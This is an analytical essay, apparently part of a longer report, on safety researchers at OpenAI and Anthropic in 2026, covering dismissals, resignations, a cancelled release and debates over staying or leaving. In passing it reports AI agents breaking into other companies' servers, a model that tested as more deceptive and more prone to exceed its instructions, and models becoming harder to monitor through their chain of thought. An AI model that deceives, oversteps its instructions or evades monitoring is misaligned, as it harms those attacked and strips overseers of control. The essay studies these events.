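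This is one of the clearest cases from any AI company of safety work changing a decision. OpenAI had planned the release, found a problem in testing, and cancelled it. That is hard to reconcile with the last step of the erosion argument, in which a team that has made many concessions ends up approving everything. OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, but its remaining safety staff could still produce a result that stopped a major release.

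The connection with outspoken employees is weaker. Jain attributed the decision to the test results and didn't mention the petition. One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, had studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, but that was part of his job, not a protest.

OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to cancel the release. It would have come about three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's servers, and the new model was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Another incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. By then the danger was hard to miss, as with NASA's refusal over Starliner. No one knows what OpenAI would have done with the same test results a year earlier.

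Jackson gives the company "a fair bit of credit" but doesn't think a private company should make this kind of decision. If OpenAI can cancel a release on its own judgment, it can also approve one that way. The cancellation applied to a single model, and OpenAI could still release a successor whenever it judged it safe enough.

OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats. They asked the company to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight.

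### Why scarce researchers have leverage

Microsoft could close its Ethics and Society team and keep launching products, but OpenAI would find it much harder to replace its best machine learning researchers. Competition for these researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. Companies also give them favorable share terms and considerable freedom to say what they think online. One OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

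If a company loses one of these researchers, its next model may get worse and a competitor's may get better. Hickson and Hinings would say that the researchers have power because the company can't easily replace their work. An ethics adviser who threatens to resign has no such power over an employer that is already thinking of closing the team.

Some of the evidence for this leverage comes from people who dislike it. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. The complaint is useful evidence because the source had no wish to flatter the researchers, though anyone frustrated by a company's changes of position might blame someone inside it.

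The leverage belongs mainly to the people who build the models. Safety staff can borrow it when those people share their concerns, as the signatures on the pacing letter suggest many did, but it doesn't protect the safety teams themselves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that several senior people had recently left:

- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems before Jain
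- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year
- Joshua Achiam, whom OpenAI had made chief futurist only that February

Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization when the break-ins came to light. People leave for many reasons, so these departures don't show that executives were pushing safety staff out. But the safety teams were losing leaders and working relationships in the same months that researchers as a group seemed to be gaining influence.

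A group also has much more of this kind of leverage than one person. OpenAI could hardly have trained its next model if all 394 signers had walked out, but it could manage without any three of them unless many of their colleagues were prepared to leave in protest.

### The October dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Before joining the company, the three started a position paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This monitoring stops working if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, or if a new design lets the model reason in a form that nobody can read.

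The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later the three published their letter and separate accounts on social media. The table combines these with reporting by NPR and by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Relevant work | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
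|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Mikita Balesni | Commitments among AI companies to keep models monitorable | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent out |
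| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

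In their four-page letter, the three also denied a rumor that they were the source for an article in The Information about a supposed new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had hurt them because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits for such designs. They mentioned another rumor, about a shared memo at board level, and said that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

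They recommended that OpenAI keep the promise Sam Altman made in September to embed outside safety auditors. They also said it should not go ahead with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor for as long as it relies on monitoring them for safety, and that it should let safety researchers speak openly with outside experts under clear written rules.

OpenAI, however, said in a statement on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

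OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI did not publish the specific grounds. It named the type of rule but not the information involved, who received it or when. The House Democrats were still asking for these facts on October 29.

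### The Signal chats

Later reports, according to Constantin, said that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI had let in to investigate the break-in. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look.

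An employer could reasonably worry about disappearing messages because they leave no record of what staff told outsiders, and OpenAI was dealing with a security breach and a damaging leak at the time. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't show that anyone sent anything secret. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. If the messages are gone, it may be impossible for either side to prove its case.

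The reported explanation also doesn't account for Wang's statement that the company gave her a different reason, the executive's email. OpenAI may have had several complaints about each of them, as its reference to repeated violations suggests, or it may have told each person only part of the reason.

### Were they dismissed for their standards?

The three did take a strict position on one important issue, the monitoring of models. Under their second recommendation, OpenAI might have to give up a design that made its models more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

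OpenAI's stated agreement with the recommendations is only weak evidence against this, because agreeing with principles its leaders had already endorsed required little of the company. Altman had already promised the first in public. On the second, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said publicly that monitorability was getting worse and that he wanted to prevent a race toward designs that nobody could monitor. A better test will come when OpenAI has to choose between a more capable design and one that it can monitor.

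Signing a public call for a slowdown was plainly not enough to get someone fired, since 394 people had signed and OpenAI dismissed three. This makes it less likely that the company was punishing public disagreement in general. It may still have had a narrower motive, such as discouraging close contact with outside evaluators, which is how Wang interprets the dismissals.

The most useful comparison would be with other OpenAI employees who handled information in the same way. If colleagues who used disappearing messages or spoke informally with METR kept their jobs, the rule probably wasn't the whole reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI also dismissed people with no connection to safety for similar conduct, its explanation would be much more convincing. Only OpenAI has the records to make this comparison.

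Anyone who works with outside evaluators has to share information their company normally protects. When the rules are vague or still being written, even a careful person may do something that investigators later call a violation. A company could then use the rules to remove someone whose views it disliked or someone who had been careless, and the two cases would look the same from outside.

By his colleagues' account, Balesni did much of what advocates of accommodation recommend. He discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported him, but none of this protected him. Informal approval depends on the people who gave it still supporting you when someone else complains. Superalignment's reliance on Ilya Sutskever had the same weakness. A written rule on which information staff may share, and with whom, would have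 protected Balesni better and given OpenAI a clearer case if he had broken it.

These dismissals therefore give the sidelining argument limited support. The order of events fits the argument, since the three had spent months pressing for more monitoring and more outside scrutiny before they were dismissed. But of the four meanings of "uncompromising", going outside the company fits this case best, and that was partly what OpenAI had asked them to do.

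### Ryan Beiermeister and the adult mode

That January, OpenAI had already dismissed another senior critic of a company plan. Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report without naming her. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false".

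She objected to a product, so her case is closer to the usual picture of a strict safety team than the October dismissals are. It is also harder to interpret. OpenAI's stated reason is unrelated to her safety work, and judging it would require evidence about how she treated a colleague. The order of events is weak evidence by itself that her objection led to her losing her job, because policy executives object to many plans and some will lose their jobs for unrelated reasons.

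If her objection did play a part, her position would help explain why she was vulnerable. She worked on policy and lacked the scarce technical skills that gave OpenAI's top researchers leverage. She also lost her job six months before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI was under less pressure to show that it listened to people who worried about safety. A single disputed case can't establish that either her role or the timing made her more vulnerable.

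### What happened after the dismissals

The House Democrats' letter of October 29, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, was the most prominent official response to the dismissals that month. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

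The signers belonged to the minority party in the House and could not force OpenAI to answer. OpenAI's earlier reply to Casar, on August 31, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring, so even a prompt reply might not have resolved many questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the November deadline or whether any of the three researchers has taken legal action.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. On October 9 OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. That commitment would mean much more once METR or another evaluator had published findings from inside the company and said what access it had received. Even an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices could learn less than METR did in August if employees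 had become afraid to talk to it.

It is hard to find out whether OpenAI's staff have become afraid. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they had worked with there were already afraid to speak and work as they had before. The three had friends at the company and may well be right, but they were also defending themselves. Some evidence points the other way. Forlini described continuing controversy among the staff, and on October 7, the day before the three published their letter, the research leader told employees in the memo that OpenAI doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Employees had probably been asking about this.

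Open argument in the first week is also weak evidence of what people will do months later. Someone may speak up for a dismissed colleague and still decide not to message an evaluator about a worrying test result. A second petition on the scale of the pacing letter would give a rough measure of staff's willingness to speak up. If far fewer than 394 people at OpenAI signed it, fear would be one explanation, although some of the original signers will have left and others may think the company has already done what they asked.

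## Resigning from AI companies in order to be heard

The economist Albert Hirschman developed his theory of voice and exit while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad. Trucks had taken much of their traffic, and in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that this competition had kept the railways from improving instead of forcing them to improve. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, which left nobody to complain loudly. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers barely noticed the missing revenue.

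Hirschman concluded that managers listen more carefully to critics who might leave. But departures can weaken the criticism that remains, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If an AI company's most worried researchers resign, they can no longer use the threat of resigning, and the colleagues who share their worries have to argue without them.

Unlike railway customers, these researchers are still affected by the product after they leave. Hirschman gave the example of parents who move their child to a private school but still live among people educated in public schools. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is in no less danger after resigning unless other people listen, the company slows down, or the person's next job does more good.

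### Three departures

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

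Coxon had little evidence against Anthropic in particular. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had worked there for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared the race would force it to cut corners later. He could describe the pressure on the company but had not seen a safety team overruled.

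He had also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that stake made it hard to dismiss his warnings as marketing, as people often do with warnings from AI companies. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though he criticized that company too.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more concerned the more senior they were.

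Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He had meant to explain his decision later, but wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. He thinks there won't be enough political will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see it. He says a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR, he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and to report near misses as well as accidents.

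David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic in early October why he left. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works as AI grows more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

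The comparison with nuclear plants has limits, because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI model might fail. But backups would help with ordinary mistakes, such as the configuration error behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

### The resignation and the break-ins

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had about 159 million views within two days, and Hubinger's reply had another 41 million. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

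By then, people had many other reasons to worry, including the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists what happened in the week before Coxon's post. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its earlier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

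An earlier resignation gives a rough idea of how much the break-ins mattered. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". In Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he says that the company's safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". This was more direct testimony about a safety team than anything Coxon offered, yet Newton recalls it causing only "a minor stir". Hubinger had also given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, without getting anywhere near 41 million views.

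So the message wasn't new, and the break-ins are the most likely reason that so many more people listened in September. But the two cases also differed in that Coxon gave up his shares, had Hubinger's support, and criticized Anthropic as it prepared to sell stock to the public. The break-ins can't explain everything, since attention surged after his post and not in July, but they had probably made people ready to believe someone like him. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* reports that Coxon himself hoped the Hugging Face attack would make companies more willing to cooperate on pacing.

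It is harder to credit Coxon with what politicians and executives did next. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill before he resigned. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation became public two days after the post, but it was about the Hugging Face attack. Sam Altman had already said in July, when employees published their open letter, that he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

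Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown fits the timing better, because he published it within days of the resignation. But the call came with the plan for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic is unlikely to have negotiated its deal with Accenture in the week that followed. It had probably begun planning before Coxon left. His resignation may have hurried the announcement without changing much of its content.

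### What became of Altman's promise

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 12, Altman backed Amodei's call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Altman was responding directly to a competitor's promise, so Coxon influenced him at most indirectly.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, about nine weeks later. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot program appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, which included METR and Apollo Research, and pointed out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the program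 didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a White House agreement and didn't mention the September promise.

The pilot may still grow into what Altman described. OpenAI also published data that month on how well its successive models predict text, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. The data is close to what Benton had asked for, since outsiders can use it to estimate how fast the models are improving.

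There is less sign that the companies slowed down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Anthropic did delay a training run at the end of that month. Investors weren't put off either. Newton puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion in the week Coxon resigned, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it went public at $1.5 trillion on November 19.

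### Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio went further than Coxon and asked safety-minded staff in general to leave. He addressed his letter of October 8 to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The companies are racing toward AI that improves itself, and none of them is prepared to build it safely.
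2. Their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. Government regulation probably won't arrive in time, even though the companies ask for it.
4. Organizations without shareholders could build safer AI, but they lack time and people.

He rejects the usual reasons for racing, which are that China must not get there first and that each American company trusts only itself. He concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public and says he isn't judging those who stay.

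This is a large concession. Coxon could describe the atmosphere at Anthropic in September, but he won't know what its next model does in testing. If everyone who shares his concerns left, outsiders would soon have fewer people to warn them and would depend more on evaluators with limited access. Benton's choice avoids part of this problem, because METR has access to non-public information from several companies, but METR has room for only a small fraction of the people Bengio is addressing.

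Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people. He says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. His interest in recruiting doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero answers the practical objection that people who leave would have nowhere to go. But the case for joining depends on LawZero producing something that the large companies adopt or governments require. If it doesn't, the people who moved there will have given up their influence over the most capable models and achieved very little.

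Bengio's appeal doesn't distinguish between employees whose resignations have different effects. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon resigns, the company loses some of its ability to build stronger models, but when someone who tests models for dangerous behavior resigns, it may build them just as fast and check them less carefully. Bengio asks both to leave because of the second point in his argument.

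### The case for staying

The best-known arguments for staying were made before Bengio's letter and don't address the summer's break-ins. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks safety teams inside the companies do the most to make AI systems safe in practice.

Shah and Bengio may disagree less about the facts than about what follows from them. Shah's colleague Neel Nanda looks for safety measures that product staff also want, because the company will adopt those. Bengio objects that safety work which helps a company ship its models doesn't slow the race. Both can be right about the same piece of work, since it might make this year's model safer but also make next year's arrive sooner. In that case, whether the work was worth doing depends on how dangerous next year's model is.

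Alignment research may also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, and says experts disagree about which research does.

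Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a broader case in an interview with Wiblin in July 2025. He thinks many people in the AI race don't want to slow down, so the race is not mainly a coordination problem. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow slightly and that people at the remaining companies would be delighted. He would like slower progress, but thinks that staying away would be bad overall.

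Karnofsky believes that by staying competitive, a careful company can do three things better than an outside group can. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, put pressure on them by attracting staff who want to work somewhere responsible, and use its own models to gather evidence about the risks. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a large financial stake in the company's success.

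A year later, parts of Karnofsky's argument looked weaker. More than 1,300 employees across the frontier companies had asked for ways to slow AI development, and two of the leading chief executives had called for slower progress. Anthropic had justified dropping its promise to pause by describing a collective action problem, which is close to the view he rejects. But one or two companies that don't want to slow down are enough to keep a race going, and executives who call for a slowdown don't always slow their own companies' work.

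*Several promising software engineers have asked me* uses the same kind of reasoning against joining. It argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than humans, and that one more safety researcher is unlikely to change this. It adds that a researcher who does make an important discovery may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company. But if one more researcher makes little difference, a single resignation probably doesn't matter much either, unless many people hear about it.

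The advice from 80,000 Hours, last substantially updated in August 2024, is more conditional. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress toward very powerful AI. It is much more positive about jobs in safety research, security and designing safety policies, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It warns that colleagues and high pay can change people's minds for bad reasons, and advises anyone who takes such a job to keep friends outside the company and be financially and psychologically ready to quit.

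Being ready to quit also makes a threat to leave credible. Someone who needs next year's shares to pay a mortgage can't easily threaten to leave, and managers may know it. But 80,000 Hours doesn't recommend taking a job mainly to change a company's culture, and says that complaining or resigning often makes no difference and could backfire. It thinks criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, which fits Hollander's theory that competent group members earn credit that lets them dissent.

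Hirschman himself saw a case for staying. He noticed that the more harm an organization does, the more its members may feel they have to stay to prevent the worst. He thought people usually said this to excuse opportunism. But he admitted that when an organization can cause a catastrophe, the world may need some "spinelessness" among its wiser members, so that some of them still have influence inside it when the crisis comes. He was thinking of governments, and he believed that American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War had shown too much spinelessness.

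Hirschman's argument only works if the people who stay still have influence when the crisis comes and are still willing to object. Rodney Rocha, an engineer at NASA when foam hit the shuttle Columbia, drafted an email objecting to how managers were handling it but didn't send it.

### Does a public exit help the people who stay?

Coxon's resignation seems to have helped his colleagues speak up. Hubinger's warning reached far more people than his earlier ones, Marks added his own, and Benton explained his move sooner than he had planned. Neither Hubinger nor Marks is known to have suffered for what he wrote. Their support helped Coxon, because outsiders who suspected him of exaggerating could hear the same thing from a senior person still at the company.

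Coxon and Hubinger's roles were more like a division of labor than the usual radical flank effect, since Hubinger agreed with Coxon instead of offering executives a more moderate alternative. Because Coxon no longer worked for the company, he could say it was acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger could confirm the danger and still attend its meetings.

Anthropic also made it easier for Hubinger to post this than most employers would have. Its leaders say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so his post was close to company policy. An employee at a company that denied the danger might have faced worse consequences for the same post.

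Departures from OpenAI have often hurt those who remained, as Superalignment's members found when they lost Ilya Sutskever and then Jan Leike. A resignation can also make managers suspicious of anyone who thinks like the person who left. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers about three weeks after Coxon's post, but nobody has produced evidence of a connection, and Coxon had moved to another company months earlier.

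If many outsiders accept Bengio's call, they might assume that anyone who stays at an AI company doesn't prioritize safety, and stop listening to the people with the best information.

### Who takes the empty jobs?

Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped because "less conscientious people" would take their place if they stopped. This has not always happened. Saachi Jain followed Johannes Heidecke as OpenAI's head of safety systems, and soon afterwards the company cancelled a major release because of poor safety results. Sometimes nobody takes the job, as when OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left.

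Resignations can weaken the influence of the researchers who stay, even if they slow the company down. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom would refuse to work on a model they thought unsafe. If 100 of the 300 resign and the company replaces them with recruits, one in ten of whom would also refuse, 210 of its 1,000 researchers would refuse. If it can't find any recruits, 200 of the remaining 900 would refuse, and its research would slow by perhaps a tenth. In both cases, a walkout by those who would refuse is a smaller threat than before.

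80,000 Hours thinks that "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak excuse for harmful work. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. Karnofsky expected progress to slow only slightly even if nobody who shares his worries worked at AI companies.

Two arguments for staying at an AI company are hard to reconcile. One is that leaving wouldn't slow the company because researchers are easy to replace, and the other is that executives listen to researchers they fear losing. If the first is true, executives have little reason to fear a departure, and the threat to leave gives researchers little voice. A safety researcher could reconcile the two by arguing that executives fear the bad publicity more than the lost work, but that depends on the public still paying attention.

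80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Automation could be one reason, because the companies are trying to build AI that does AI research. A company that needs fewer researchers loses less when one resigns, and has less reason to listen to those who threaten to.
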